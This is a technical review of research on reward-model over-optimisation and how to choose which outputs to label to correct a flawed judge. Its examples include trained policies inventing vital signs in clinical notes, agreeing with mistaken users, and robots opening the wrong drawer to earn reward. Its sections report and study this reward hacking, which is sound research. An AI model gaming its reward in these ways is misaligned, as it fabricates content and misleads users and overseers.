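Labels on the policy's own outputs can correct only the errors those outputs contain. Suppose the policy produces a bad output once in 10,000 samples, and the reward model scores it two points above everything else. A batch of 1,000 labelled samples has only a 10% chance of including it. Yet with β = 5, exponential tilting would make the trained policy produce it 69% of the time.

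Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, ask which outputs developers should label if they can afford only one round of labels. The developers draw n outputs from a query distribution, obtain their true rewards, correct the reward model and then train the policy once. The reward model is usually a language model with a grading prompt, so the paper calls it the judge. It compares three query distributions:

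- the *base* distribution, which consists of samples from the policy before training
- the *judge-optimised* distribution, which consists of samples from a trial policy trained against the uncorrected judge
- the *envelope* distribution, which shifts weight from the trial policy's common outputs towards its rare ones.

The trial policy shows where training would lead. The developers then discard it and train the base policy again, using the corrected judge.

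### One good output and ten bad ones

Dandapanthula and colleagues first analyse a policy with one good output and K bad ones. The good output has a true reward of 0, which the judge scores correctly. Each bad output has a true reward of −1, but the judge gives it a positive score γ. The base policy produces bad outputs with total probability ε, divided equally among them. Labelling an output corrects the judge's score for that output only.

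Take K = 10, ε = 1%, γ = 1 and β = 10. On the base policy's outputs, the judge's average error is only 0.02. After training against this judge, the policy produces bad outputs 99.6% of the time. Correcting nine of the ten hardly helps, because the policy then produces the tenth 95.7% of the time. The developers therefore have to find all ten:

| Query distribution | Chance of drawing a particular bad output | Average number of labels to find all ten |
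|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.1% | 2,929 |
| Judge-optimised | 10.0% | 29 |
| Envelope | 9.1% | 32 |

In general, the envelope needs on the order of K log K labels, and the base distribution needs about 1/ε times as many. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that no query distribution can do better than order K log K, since even one that drew only bad outputs would draw some of them repeatedly before finding the rest.

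Real reward models usually generalise from one label to similar outputs. If all ten bad outputs shared an obvious fault, one label might correct them all. Finding the first bad output would then take about 100 labels when sampling from the base distribution and one or two when sampling from the envelope. Both numbers are much smaller than they would be without generalisation, but their ratio is about the same.

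### Coverage and the envelope

The theory behind the envelope starts from a bound on *regret*, which is how far the trained policy falls short of the policy that the true reward would have produced. Both policies are judged by their true reward minus the usual KL penalty. If h is the true reward, r the corrected judge and ρ the query distribution, then

regret ≤ (β/2) · C · Var_ρ(h − r).

The variance is the *recalibration error*, the error that remains on the kind of outputs the developers labelled. It is a variance because adding a constant to every score doesn't affect the policy. C, the *coverage factor*, is the largest ratio of the probability that a policy gives an output to the probability that ρ gives it, across all policies that training could produce from a blend of r and h.

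The proof uses the fact that the regret is 1/β times the KL divergence between the two trained policies. That divergence is β²/2 times a weighted average of the variance of h − r under the blended policies. Replacing those policies with ρ increases the variance by at most a factor of C. This bound uses the maximum probability ratio instead of the average used in the chi-squared bound for distribution shift, so it is cruder but easier to minimise.

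More labels reduce the recalibration error, and the choice of ρ determines the coverage factor. Nobody knows h, so Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that h and r both belong to a set of rewards close to the original judge. For each output y, let π̄(y) be the highest probability that any policy trained on a reward in this set would give y. The envelope distribution is π̄ divided by its sum over all outputs, Z.

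The envelope minimises the worst-case coverage factor because the ratio of π̄ to the envelope is Z for every output. Any other distribution gives at least one output less probability than the envelope does, so the ratio of π̄ to that distribution exceeds Z for that output. Shtarkov proved the underlying theorem in 1987, in work on data compression.

In the example with ten bad outputs, the worst-case coverage factor is 1,000 for the base distribution, 223 for the judge-optimised one and 11 for the envelope. The judge-optimised factor is high because the trial policy almost never produces the good output. This did no harm in the example because the judge scored that output correctly, but the worst case allows for the judge misscoring it.

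The envelope has a simple formula if "close" means two things: the corrections to the judge have a variance of at most M² on the trial policy's outputs, and no two corrections differ by more than S. If the trial policy gives an output the probability s, then

π̄ = s / (s + (1 − s) · exp(−βσ)), where σ is the smaller of M/√(s(1 − s)) and S.

For example, if βσ is 3, the formula multiplies a probability of 50% by 1.9, 10% by 6.9 and 0.1% by 19.7, before dividing by Z. The multiplier never exceeds exp(βS). Without that limit, the envelope would be almost uniform over all rare outputs, and nearly all of a language model's rare outputs are meaningless text.

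### The cost of sampling from the envelope

Developers can draw from the envelope by *rejection sampling*. They sample from the trial policy, always keep the rarest outputs and discard some of the more common ones. This takes little compute if βS is small, but in the example with ten bad outputs, with M = 1 and S = 2, they would keep only about one sample in 44 million.

The alternative is to train a policy with a bonus for rare outputs, (1/β) log(π̄/s), so that its ordinary samples follow the envelope. In small simulated problems, training with natural gradient reproduced the envelope every time, but training with the more common Adam optimiser often did not fully reproduce it at β = 6. Nobody has yet shown that this works for a large language model.

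For long texts, rejection sampling in effect filters by probability. Any particular clinical note has a tiny probability s, so the formula gives it an acceptance probability of about 1/(1 + s · exp(βS)). A longer note usually has a lower probability because it has more words, so the filter probably accepts long notes more often, whether or not their content is unusual.

### Invented vital signs in clinical notes

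In the main experiment, the policy is Qwen3-4B, a small language model that writes clinical notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations. The judge is Qwen3-8B, prompted to score the completeness of nine parts of the note, such as the examination and the vital signs. GPT-5.6 Terra supplies the true reward, a quality score from 0 to 1, and counts the invented readings.

The judge rewards notes that contain vital signs, even if the policy made them up. In one conversation, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal, but the note gave exact figures for blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate, temperature and oxygen level. The judge gave this note 18 out of 18, while the reference model gave it 0.5 and counted six invented values. Only 1.6% of the base policy's notes contain three or more invented readings.

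Dandapanthula and colleagues labelled eight notes from either the base policy or the envelope. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, used the eight labels to rewrite the judge's grading instructions. They then trained the policy with DPO and tested it on 16 new conversations. The table gives averages over three runs:

| Training updates | Three or more invented readings, base labels | Three or more invented readings, envelope labels | Quality, base labels | Quality, envelope labels |
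|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.651 | 0.651 |
| 32 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.663 | 0.659 |
| 64 | 15.1% | 2.1% | 0.589 | 0.666 |
| 128 | 19.8% | 1.0% | 0.563 | 0.658 |

With base labels, the original judge's completeness score rose from 0.830 to 0.875 while quality fell, which is over-optimisation. With envelope labels, the score rose to 0.852 and quality stayed about the same. Training with envelope labels therefore prevented the fall in quality but did not clearly improve the policy's notes.

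The two versions were equally good after 32 updates, so a short test would have missed the problem. This fits Shang and colleagues' result that errors on improbable outputs hardly affect early training. In a simple case with rewards between −1 and 1, their result guarantees that the policy changes by less than 1% over one unit of training time if the wrongly scored outputs start with a total probability below about 1 in 2 million. For two units, the guarantee requires a starting probability below about 1 in 50 billion.

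In one run, the instructions rewritten using base labels did warn against inventing individual readings when the doctor had said only that the vital signs were normal. But they only reduced the score for such errors, while the instructions rewritten using envelope labels set it to zero for any invented set of readings. After 64 updates, 13 of 64 notes had three or more invented readings with base labels, 15 with the original judge and none with envelope labels. The difference between base and envelope labels therefore came partly from how severely the new instructions penalised the fault.

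The size of the benefit is uncertain. One of the three runs produced 26 of the 38 bad notes behind the 19.8% figure, and the 95% interval for the difference after 128 updates is 5 to 41 percentage points. Dandapanthula and colleagues also kept the labels and instructions from one run and repeated only the policy training, with two new random seeds. In those repeats, 10 of 128 notes had three or more invented readings with envelope labels, compared with 15 of 128 with base labels.

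An earlier version with different models gave a similar result in a single run. The rate was 0.8% before training, 22.1% after training against the uncorrected judge, 17.4% with base labels and 0.2% with envelope labels. In both versions, a language model replaced the doctors whose judgement defines the true reward. If the model misses a kind of error, that error will go undetected in both the labels and the final test.

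The theory gives no useful guarantee for this experiment. It assumes that the true reward is close to the judge, which developers usually can't check. The assumption held automatically here because M was 1 and S was at least 2, which allows any reward between 0 and 1. But Z is the acceptance rate times exp(βS), so with β = 10 and about 80% of samples accepted, it is at least 390 million. A bound that large rules out nothing, so the case for the envelope depends on the measured results.

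### Agreement with a mistaken user

The second experiment removes most of these complications. Qwen3.8-27B answers trivia questions after the user has suggested a wrong answer. It can give only the correct answer or the user's, and it has a short factual text that supports the correct one, so it is wrong 3.1% of the time. The judge is the same model, instructed to reward agreement with the user. Because there are only two possible answers, Dandapanthula and colleagues can calculate the exponential tilt exactly. They correct the judge by replacing its score with the true reward for each labelled answer.

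With β = 4, training against the uncorrected judge raises the error rate to 37.7%. The table shows the effect of labels on 58 questions, which have 116 possible answers between them:

| Query distribution | Error after 256 labels | Average draws to label all 116 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 33.5% | over 14,000 |
| Judge-optimised | 4.8% | 1,055 |
| Envelope | 2.1% | 450 |

The base policy gives the right answer 97% of the time, so most labels on its samples confirm scores that were already harmless. The envelope draws the wrong answer half the time. It also gives a lower error for the same number of distinct answers labelled. After 58, the error is 19.4% with the envelope and 36.9% with the base distribution.

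This test isolates the effect of the query distribution, but it is artificial. The developers measure the error on the same questions they labelled, so the corrected judge never has to generalise. Unlike with clinical notes, they could also list all 116 answers and label each once, which would reduce the error to 0.06% with fewer than half of the 256 labels.

### When the trial policy's own samples are enough

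Most of the benefit in these experiments may come from looking at the trial policy's outputs, with or without the envelope's reweighting. Dandapanthula and colleagues repeated the clinical experiment with labels taken directly from the trial policy. They also tried a stronger version of the envelope that accepts only half of the trial policy's samples. After 64 updates, the results for 192 notes were:

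| Source of the eight labelled notes | Notes with three or more invented readings | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 29 | 0.589 |
| Trial policy | 1 | 0.680 |
| Envelope, about 80% accepted | 4 | 0.666 |
| Envelope, about 50% accepted | 11 | 0.630 |

The results get worse as the reweighting gets stronger, though the differences between the last three rows could be due to chance. The trial policy and the milder envelope are hard to tell apart because 17 of the 24 notes each chose were the same. Notes from the policy trained with the trial policy's labels also contained about one fewer unsupported claim on average, and that difference is less likely to be due to chance.

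The reweighting matters more when the judge overrates some bad outputs more than others. In a simulation with β = 2, four equally rare bad outputs had judge scores of 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. The trial policy produced the one scored 8 almost every time and the one scored 5 only about 0.25% of the time, so a batch of 64 labels had about a 15% chance of including the latter. Correcting only the top score would leave a policy that produces one of the other three bad outputs 98% of the time. Labels from the trial policy therefore removed little of the regret, while 64 envelope labels removed nearly all of it.

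Mixing the trial policy's samples with the base policy's didn't help, because the remaining bad outputs were rare in both. Several rounds might help, because after the developers correct the first bad output, a new trial policy would mostly produce the second, which they could then label. Iterated retraining works this way but requires another training run each round. Dandapanthula and colleagues leave repeated rounds of their own method to future work.

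The envelope cannot distinguish a harmful rare output from a harmless one until someone labels it, so it needs more labels when there are more harmless ones. In the simulation, with one harmless rare output alongside the four harmful ones, 16 labels removed more than 90% of the regret. This took 32 labels with five harmless outputs and 64 with 13. A real language model has far more harmless rare outputs, so a practical envelope has to stay close to the trial policy. The simulation also used the true reward to set M and S, which developers couldn't do.

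If the judge gives good, ordinary replies low scores, the trial policy stops producing them, so its samples can't reveal this mistake either, though the base policy's samples would. In theory the envelope covers this case too, since it shifts weight back to replies the trial policy has stopped producing, but neither of the two main experiments tests it.

Another way to find overrated outputs is to train a policy to search for them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) rewards such a policy for outputs that one reward model scores highly and a second scores very low, and keeps those where the disagreement is unusually large compared with ordinary outputs. This covers more errors than waiting for them to appear in normal training, but it can't find errors that the two reward models share.

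### Errors among the highest scores

Average measures of accuracy say little about these errors. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, derive the true reward of a trained policy when the starting policy's true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and so are its proxy rewards. If g(u) is the true reward of outputs with a proxy reward of u, the trained policy's average true reward is

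∫ g(u) · β exp(βu) / (exp(β) − 1) du, for u from 0 to 1.

The exponential gives by far the most weight to outputs with the highest proxy rewards. A reward model that reverses the order of the best half of the outputs ranks 75% of pairs correctly, and so does one that reverses the order of the worst half. If the errors are in the worst half, the policy's average true reward at β = 20 is 0.95, almost exactly what a perfect reward model would give. If they are in the best half, the average rises from 0.5 before training to a peak of about 0.63 near β = 5, then falls to 0.55 at β = 20.

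Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers should focus on distinguishing excellent outputs from good ones. Their formula also covers reward models that give terrible outputs top scores. A reward model that moves the worst 1% of outputs to the top but otherwise keeps the correct order still ranks 98% of pairs correctly. At β = 100, 63% of the trained policy's outputs come from that worst 1%, although the policy has moved only 3.6 nats from its starting point.

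The excellent outputs come from stronger models. GPT-4.1 writes a list of grading criteria for each prompt, compares two strong answers and adds criteria that distinguish them. On medical questions, a policy trained on the initial criteria beat a reference model 21.7% of the time. Refining the criteria with one comparison raised this to 22.4% when the answers came from a weaker model and 26.5% when they came from a stronger one. Four comparisons between answers from a varied set of strong models raised it to 34.4% and delayed over-optimisation. GPT-4.1 also judged which model won, but the policy's score on HealthBench, a separate test based on experts' criteria, rose as well, from 0.300 to 0.351.

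The same strong answers didn't help a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. The policy's win rate was 26.8% when the reward model was trained on the policy's own outputs and 22.4% when it was trained on the strong answers. Using both raised the win rate to 30.7% but left the HealthBench score unchanged, so the extra wins may reflect style. A network can easily learn superficial differences between two models' writing, which written criteria tend to leave out. This may be less of a problem for envelope samples, because they come from a version of the same policy. The clinical experiment corrected its judge by rewriting instructions, so it doesn't show how well a network would learn from eight envelope labels.

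For best-of-N, the number of samples determines how much of the top of the range matters. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write the expected true reward as

V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N u^(N−1) du, for u from 0 to 1,

where Q(u) is the average true reward of outputs whose proxy score exceeds a fraction u of the others. At N = 64, nearly half the chosen outputs come from the top 1% of scores. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, an error confined to the top 0.1% can change the result by at most 0.01 at N = 10 but by up to 0.63 at N = 1,000. A test with few samples therefore can't detect it.

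*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* gives a rough estimate of where the decline begins when the scores of correct and incorrect answers both follow bell curves. If correct answers score higher on average by m, and the standard deviation of incorrect answers' scores is larger by d, the highest-scoring incorrect answer catches up at about

N = exp(m² / 2d²).

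With m = 1, that is about 7 samples when d = 0.5 and about 270,000 when d = 0.2. A developer who tested the second reward model with a few hundred samples would see only improvement.

It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers per question. The answers scored in the top eighth were worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in programming. With one of those reward models, accuracy peaked at two samples and was 5.9 percentage points lower at 32. Ordinary ranking accuracy was about as good as their measure of the top scores at predicting which combinations would benefit from fewer samples.

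That is reassuring about errors common enough to appear among 32 answers, but it doesn't rule out errors that occur once in 10,000, which policy training can reach. Choosing the best of 270,000 samples moves the policy by only about 11.5 nats, whereas Wolf and colleagues' policies moved by 200 or more. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because much of the movement in reinforcement learning comes from changes that don't raise the score.

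### What small perturbations can reach

Small perturbations produce outputs close to the policy's own, so they tend to miss the same distant errors that the policy's samples miss. If the perturbations are Gaussian and the reward model overrates a region that begins five standard deviations away in some direction, only about one perturbation in 3.5 million reaches it. At two standard deviations, about one in 44 does. Drawing more perturbations of the same size is therefore a poor way to search for distant errors.

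This may not matter for a policy that outputs a path or a scene description and changes it in short steps. The policy can't reach the overrated region without first coming close to it, and the perturbations move with the policy. If the developers refit often enough, they will start to see the region when it is one or two perturbation radii away.

A language model can change more abruptly, because an output can become common without any similar output becoming common first. The size of the change in one round of training then depends on how much the round can multiply an output's odds. Suppose 100 labelled samples include no example of a fault. The policy's rate for that fault is probably below 3%, since a higher rate would have produced an example at least 95% of the time. If the next round can multiply the fault's odds by at most 7.4 (a score advantage of 2 after multiplying by β), the rate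 afterwards should be no higher than about 19%. With a limit of 150, it could reach 82%.

Short rounds can therefore expose a rare error before it becomes common. An error that starts at a rate of 0.1%, and whose odds grow 7.4-fold each round, would reach 0.7% after one round, 5.2% after two and 29% after three. With 100 new labels before each round, the chance that a batch includes the error is 10% before the first round, 52% before the second and over 99% before the third. Training for all three rounds after a single batch would produce the same 29% rate, with a 90% chance that the batch had not included the error.

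If developers can collect only one round of labels, the results favour training a trial policy first and labelling its outputs. Perturbations could still help after that. Small changes to the wording of an ordinary clinical note would rarely add invented readings, and developers could add them deliberately only if they already suspected the fault. Once the trial policy has produced a note with invented readings, they could remove the readings and label both versions, giving the reward model a pair that differs only in that fault. Dandapanthula and colleagues did not test this combination.

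## Biased labels, feedback loops and checks on the reward model

Correcting the judge for clinical notes worked because the labelling model could detect invented readings. If that model had also rated notes higher for merely looking complete, its labels on the trial policy's notes would have repeated the judge's mistake.

In the quadratic example, suppose the labeller is biased and overrates every output by a, so the label is 3a − a² instead of 2a − a². A line fitted around the current output then has a slope of 3 − 2a. The policy converges as smoothly as before, but it stops at a = 1.5, where the true reward is 0.75 instead of 1. More labels or more frequent refits would only bring it to 1.5 more reliably, and the reward model would pass any test that used the same labeller.

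### Rewards for acting on the wrong object

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a blind spot of this kind in reward models for robots. In its main task, a robot arm must open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward model, Robometer, scores camera images of each attempt against the instruction. Before training, it gave an average score of 0.64 to successful attempts and 0.61 to *wrong-object failures*, in which the robot opened the upper drawer instead. The average over all attempts was only 0.32, because in most failures the robot achieved very little.

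The policy started with 17.2% successes and 14.1% wrong-object failures. Training changed these rates by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Reward used for training | Successes | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Task completion, read from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer with re-rendered images | +14.1 | +1.9 |

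The effect also appeared on a physical robot, where wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training on Robometer and to 10.0% after training on task completion.

The exponential tilt explains why both outcomes became more common. If a strong KL penalty lets training change the policy only slightly, the logarithm of an outcome's share changes in proportion to the outcome's average reward minus the policy's overall average reward. Successes and wrong-object failures both scored well above 0.32, so both replaced the low-scoring failures. The true reward therefore rose while wrong-object failures became more common, and a developer who watched only the success rate would have seen steady progress.

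The usual accuracy test did not reveal the problem either. Robometer ranked a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a random wrong-object failure only 54% of the time. Wrong-object failures made up about 17% of all failures, so they had little effect on the overall figure. Even if Robometer had ranked all of them above every success, it would have been about 76%.

Luo and colleagues turned this explanation into a check to run before training. Developers label the initial policy's attempts by type of outcome, then compare the average score of each bad type with that of the attempts it could replace. In the drawer task, a bad type could replace any other attempt. In a second task, stacking cubes, the policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the wrong cube mainly replaced stacking the right one. The check predicted that wrong-cube stacks would become more common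 in one of three arrangements of the cubes. After training on Robometer, they rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two. The check was right in all nine studies, although Luo and colleagues made two of the predictions after training. It needs at most 512 labelled attempts, whereas one training run uses 5,040.

RoboReward-8B, a second reward model, would be a poor source of labels here because it gave both successes and wrong-object failures an average score of 0.95. Refitting Robometer to RoboReward-8B's scores for the policy's latest attempts would train it to make the same mistake. Luo and colleagues also trained a network on the simulator's own records of success and failure. This network did not have the fault, and using it to train the policy raised success without raising wrong-object failures.

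Training examples need to be difficult as well as correctly labelled. A reward model can separate most of the policy's failures from its successes by detecting whether any drawer has opened, so training on those examples does little to teach it which drawer the instruction names. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle one. They therefore call for *hard negatives*, meaning failures in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong object. These failures differ from successes only in the object, which is the detail the reward model fails to take into account.

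They tested a fix that changes the images instead of the reward model. After each simulated attempt, they put every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, render the images again and score them with Robometer. An attempt that opened only the upper drawer now looks as if nothing happened, and the average score of wrong-object failures falls from 0.61 to 0.19. This method requires a simulator and a list of the objects that matter, but no labels.

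### Altered demonstrations and the policy's own failures

Developers can make hard negatives by perturbing successes. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *World Models Dream of Success* for robot *world models*, networks that predict what will happen if a robot carries out a given sequence of actions. One of these, Cosmos Policy, also predicts a value for how well the task will go, which makes it a kind of reward model. It gave a value above 0.5 to 79% of the sequences that failed when Xu and colleagues ran them in a simulator.

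The CureWM method starts from successful demonstrations. It keeps the first part of each one and alters the rest by various amounts, for example by opening the gripper too early or tilting the wrist. Running each altered version in the simulator shows whether it succeeds. The world model learned from all 822 versions in the training data, of which 242 failed and 580 succeeded.

Xu and colleagues also compared these artificial failures with the policy's own. They trained one model on 140 failures from altered demonstrations and another on 140 fresh failures from the policy, with the same number from each task and the same successful examples. The average value of successful actions was 0.124 higher than that of failed ones with the artificial failures, and 0.014 higher with the policy's own. Without either set of failures, the gap was 0.003.

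A likely reason is that altering a demonstration gives two outcomes from the same starting point. If each scene in the data comes with only one series of actions, a model can fit every outcome from the scene alone. But when a pair has the same scene and opposite outcomes, a model that ignores the actions must give both the same probability of success. Its cross-entropy loss on the pair is then at least 2 log 2, or about 1.39, while a model that uses the actions can bring the loss close to zero. This also fits the earlier result from Patel and colleagues, whose network barely improved a text detector when trained only on the detector's own boxes.

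However, the test favoured the artificial failures. All 484 of its failures were demonstrations altered in the same ways as in training. The two sets of training failures also differed in type and timing, and Xu and colleagues do not conclude that a policy's own failures are ineffective in general. A reward model has to score what the policy will do next, which this comparison doesn't measure.

When Xu and colleagues labelled all 822 altered versions as failures, including the 580 that had succeeded, the value gap on the test set fell from 0.282 to 0.103. The model had learned to predict failure everywhere, and even successful actions in the training examples had an average value of only 0.147. RL4Seg, the system for heart scans, similarly counts every pixel changed by a perturbation as an error. Correct labels did not entirely remove the problem in Xu and colleagues' experiment, where the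 share of successful test examples with values of 0.5 or less still rose from 31% to 38%. Developers who add failures to the training data therefore need to check the scores of good outputs as well.

### Searching for misscored replies

Text has no obvious equivalent of opening a robot's gripper early, so developers may not know which alterations would expose a reward model's mistakes. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presents REFORM, a method that uses the reward model itself to look for good replies that it scores low and bad replies that it scores high.

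To find a good reply with a low score, REFORM starts with a policy trained on human preferences. At each step it takes the policy's most likely next tokens and picks the one that gives the text so far the lowest reward, with an extra term to keep the text readable. To find a bad reply with a high score, it uses a policy trained on the reversed preferences and picks the tokens that raise the reward. It keeps a new reply only if the reward model gets the order wrong, for instance by scoring a supposedly good reply below the one that people rejected. It adds the corrected pairs to the training data. Pathmanathan and Huang did this for 5% of the original pairs, which enlarged the dataset by about 10%, and retrained the reward model from scratch.

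The new reward models usually did better than the old ones when another language model padded the test replies, repeated harmful phrases or misspelled harmful words, but slightly worse when it put harmful words in capitals. Accuracy on unaltered replies fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other, but these drops could be due to chance because each dataset had only 512 test pairs. A language model judged replies from policies trained on the new reward models to be about as harmless as before or slightly more so. These results don't show whether over-optimisation would begin later.

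REFORM's weak point is its labels. It treats a reply as good because a good policy wrote it, even though it searches for replies that the reward model scores low. Suppose 5% of that policy's replies are bad, and the reward model gives low scores to 90% of the bad replies and 5% of the good ones. Almost half of the low-scoring replies would then be bad, and REFORM would train the reward model to prefer them. Pathmanathan and Huang used two other language models to check whether the generated replies were really good or bad, and they suggest that people could label the replies before training, which would leave REFORM only to choose which replies to label.

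### The policy's influence on the reward model

Even with perfect labels, refitting creates a feedback loop, because the policy's outputs determine what the reward model learns. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, describe this loop as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The policy moves first by choosing its parameters θ. The reward model responds with the parameters φ*(θ) that minimise its loss on the policy's outputs. If J is the average proxy reward minus the KL penalty, the policy's full objective is

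F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ)),

and the chain rule gives its slope as

dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ*/dθ).

PPO and similar methods use only the first term, which treats the reward model as fixed. The other term, which Gauthier and colleagues call *parameter steering*, measures how a change in the policy would alter the refitted reward model and therefore the policy's future rewards.

The quadratic example shows how much this term can matter. Suppose the reward model is a line through zero, r(a) = w · a, and the developers label the policy's exact output and refit after every small step. The fit gives w = (2a − a²)/a = 2 − a. With w held fixed, the proxy increases with a as long as w is positive, so the policy moves past the true reward's peak at a = 1 and stops at a = 2, where the true reward is zero. The missing term is a · dw/da = −a. Adding it to 2 − a gives 2 − 2a, the slope of the true reward,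 so the policy stops at a = 1.

After each refit in this example, the reward model gives the policy's current output exactly the right score, but its slope is wrong. Perturbations would correct the slope if the model's line had an intercept. It has none, so the line must pass through zero wherever the labels are, and perturbations would hardly help.

Gauthier and colleagues use the term *alignment collapse* for the general case, in which a policy keeps exploiting a reward model despite the refits. They show that the full slope is the ordinary policy gradient for a different reward,

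r(x, y) + ḡ · I(x, y).

Here I(x, y) is how the reward model's parameters would change if output y counted slightly more in its training data, and ḡ is how those parameters affect the average score of the policy's outputs. Labels on an overrated output tend to pull scores down, so this formula usually gives such an output a lower reward.

Their remedy, *foresighted policy optimization* (FPO), adds an approximation of the second term to the reward. The exact term would require inverting a matrix with one row and one column for every parameter of the reward model. For squared error, the approximation is

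−γ · (r − h) · ‖∇r‖²,

where h is the true reward, ∇r is the gradient of the score with respect to the reward model's parameters, and γ sets the strength. It penalises overrated outputs and favours underrated ones. The strength matters. In the example with a line through zero, the policy stops at the true peak if γ is 1 but at about 1.6 if γ is 0.1.

This version needs the true reward of every output it scores. A less demanding variant replaces the correction with the change in an output's score between the last two versions of the reward model, because a falling score suggests that the earlier version overestimated the reward.

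Neither version can correct for a biased labeller. With labels of 3a − a², the full objective in the line example is a · w = 3a − a², so a policy that used the exact steering term would stop at a = 1.5. That is still much better than ordinary training, which would continue to a = 3.

In one simulation, the policy had to find a peak in a ten-dimensional space, and the reward model was a network with two layers of 32 units. Standard training with refitting stayed well short of the peak, while FPO with access to true rewards came close. Two simpler changes also largely removed the problem, which were widening the layers to 256 units and keeping every past label instead of only the newest 50. Keeping the newest 500 didn't help consistently. The benefit of keeping every label agrees with Wolf and colleagues' finding that reward models do best when developers pool the labels from all rounds.

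Gauthier and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, for 500 steps. At each step it wrote eight short replies and learned from the one with the highest reward. The true reward depended on how probable a frozen Llama model considered the reply. Another language model then compared the trained policies' answers to 817 questions designed to attract common misconceptions:

| Comparison with standard training | FPO better | Standard better | Ties |
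|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true rewards | 440 | 256 | 121 |
| FPO with changes in score | 242 | 201 | 374 |

The larger win may come partly from extra information, because FPO with true rewards scored all eight replies with the frozen model before choosing one. The smaller win doesn't have this problem, but it comes from a single training run. The comparison also doesn't show whether standard training made the policy worse than it was at the start, so the evidence for alignment collapse in language models is still limited.

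### Measuring the reward model during training

Accuracy on held-out data measures how well a reward model judges outputs like those in the old dataset, but training moves the policy away from them. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, instead measured a reward model on the policy's own outputs throughout training. They work for FuturixAI and tested the company's own reward model, which estimates the probability that a maths solution's final answer is correct. They calibrated it on 1,024 labelled solutions from four other language models, then froze it.

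Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the policy, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, for 100 steps with GRPO. They checked all 25,600 of its solutions with a program but did not use the results to train it. From these results they calculated the *reward–truth gap*, which is the average reward minus the share of correct solutions. The gap stayed between −0.04 and −0.06, so the reward model scored solutions slightly too low on average, and its scores did not become inflated as the policy changed. They also trained another policy with an ordinary language-model judge built from the same underlying model. The judge's gap was between −0.09 and −0.13, and its calibration error was 0.141, compared with 0.074 for the reward model.

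The better-calibrated reward didn't clearly produce a better policy. Accuracy on a standard maths test rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with the company's reward model and to 75.5% with the ordinary judge, and the 1.3-point gap between the two could be noise. For GRPO, the ranking of solutions to the same problem matters more than calibration. When exactly one of eight solutions was correct, the company's model ranked it first 59% of the time, and the ordinary judge did so 52% of the time.

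The gap can also change because the inputs change. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the policy usually failed, the reward model's average probability was 0.28, although 17% of the solutions were correct. The share of wrong solutions that the model classified as correct stayed at 9–10% during training, so the gap wasn't a sign of growing exploitation. Developers therefore need to compare the gap with its value at the start of training, on the same kinds of input.

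An average gap can miss a small group of badly overrated outputs. If 3% of outputs score 0.9 too high, the average rises by only 0.027. With 100 labelled outputs and individual errors of about 0.3, the measured gap has a standard error of 0.03, so this rise would not stand out from sampling error. Labelling some of the highest-scoring outputs separately makes such a group much easier to find. Agnihotri and Kapoor's run was also a mild test, with 100 steps, one random seed and a reward model about 15 times the size of the policy.

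### Test scores that fall as the policy improves

Some measurements on the policy's own outputs give false alarms. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, study rewards made up of several checks. For example, a maths solution may have to use the required format and also reach the correct answer. Suppose developers test the format checker by how often it ranks a fully successful solution above an unsuccessful one. The result is

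(1 − q) · A_own + q · A_cross,

where q is the share of unsuccessful solutions that have the right format. A_own is how often the checker ranks a success above a badly formatted solution, and A_cross is how often it ranks a success above a well-formatted solution with the wrong answer. For a perfect format checker, A_own is 1 and A_cross is 0.5, because it can't tell those two apart. The test result is then 1 − q/2.

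As the policy learns the format, q rises and the test result falls. In an experiment on school maths problems, training raised the policy's success rate from 30% to 65% and q from 16% to 96%. A perfect format checker's result would have fallen from 0.92 to 0.52, close to chance. The actual checker's result fell from 0.92 to 0.51, although it still ranked successes above badly formatted solutions 99.5% of the time.

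The test can even give a worse checker a higher score. In an engine-design task, a learned checker for feasible designs had an A_own of 0.966 and an A_cross of 0.519, while an exact checker had 1 and 0.5. The learned checker scores higher whenever q exceeds about 0.64. The actual q was 0.97, so the learned checker scored 0.532 and the exact checker 0.515.

A developer who saw the falling score might refit the checker on the policy's latest outputs, which could cause real damage. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this with policies that design software for analysing heart signals. The checker has to recognise designs that fit within a device's time and memory limits. By the end of training, the policies rarely broke those limits, so their new outputs contained few examples of the fault. The table shows how often each checker ranked an acceptable design above an unacceptable one, on outputs from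 the policy before training:

| Data for refitting | Llama, neural network | Llama, decision trees | Phi, neural network | Phi, decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refit | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| New outputs, labelled for overall success | 0.883 | 0.567 | 0.908 | 0.519 |
| New outputs, labelled for the limits | 0.999 | 0.765 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
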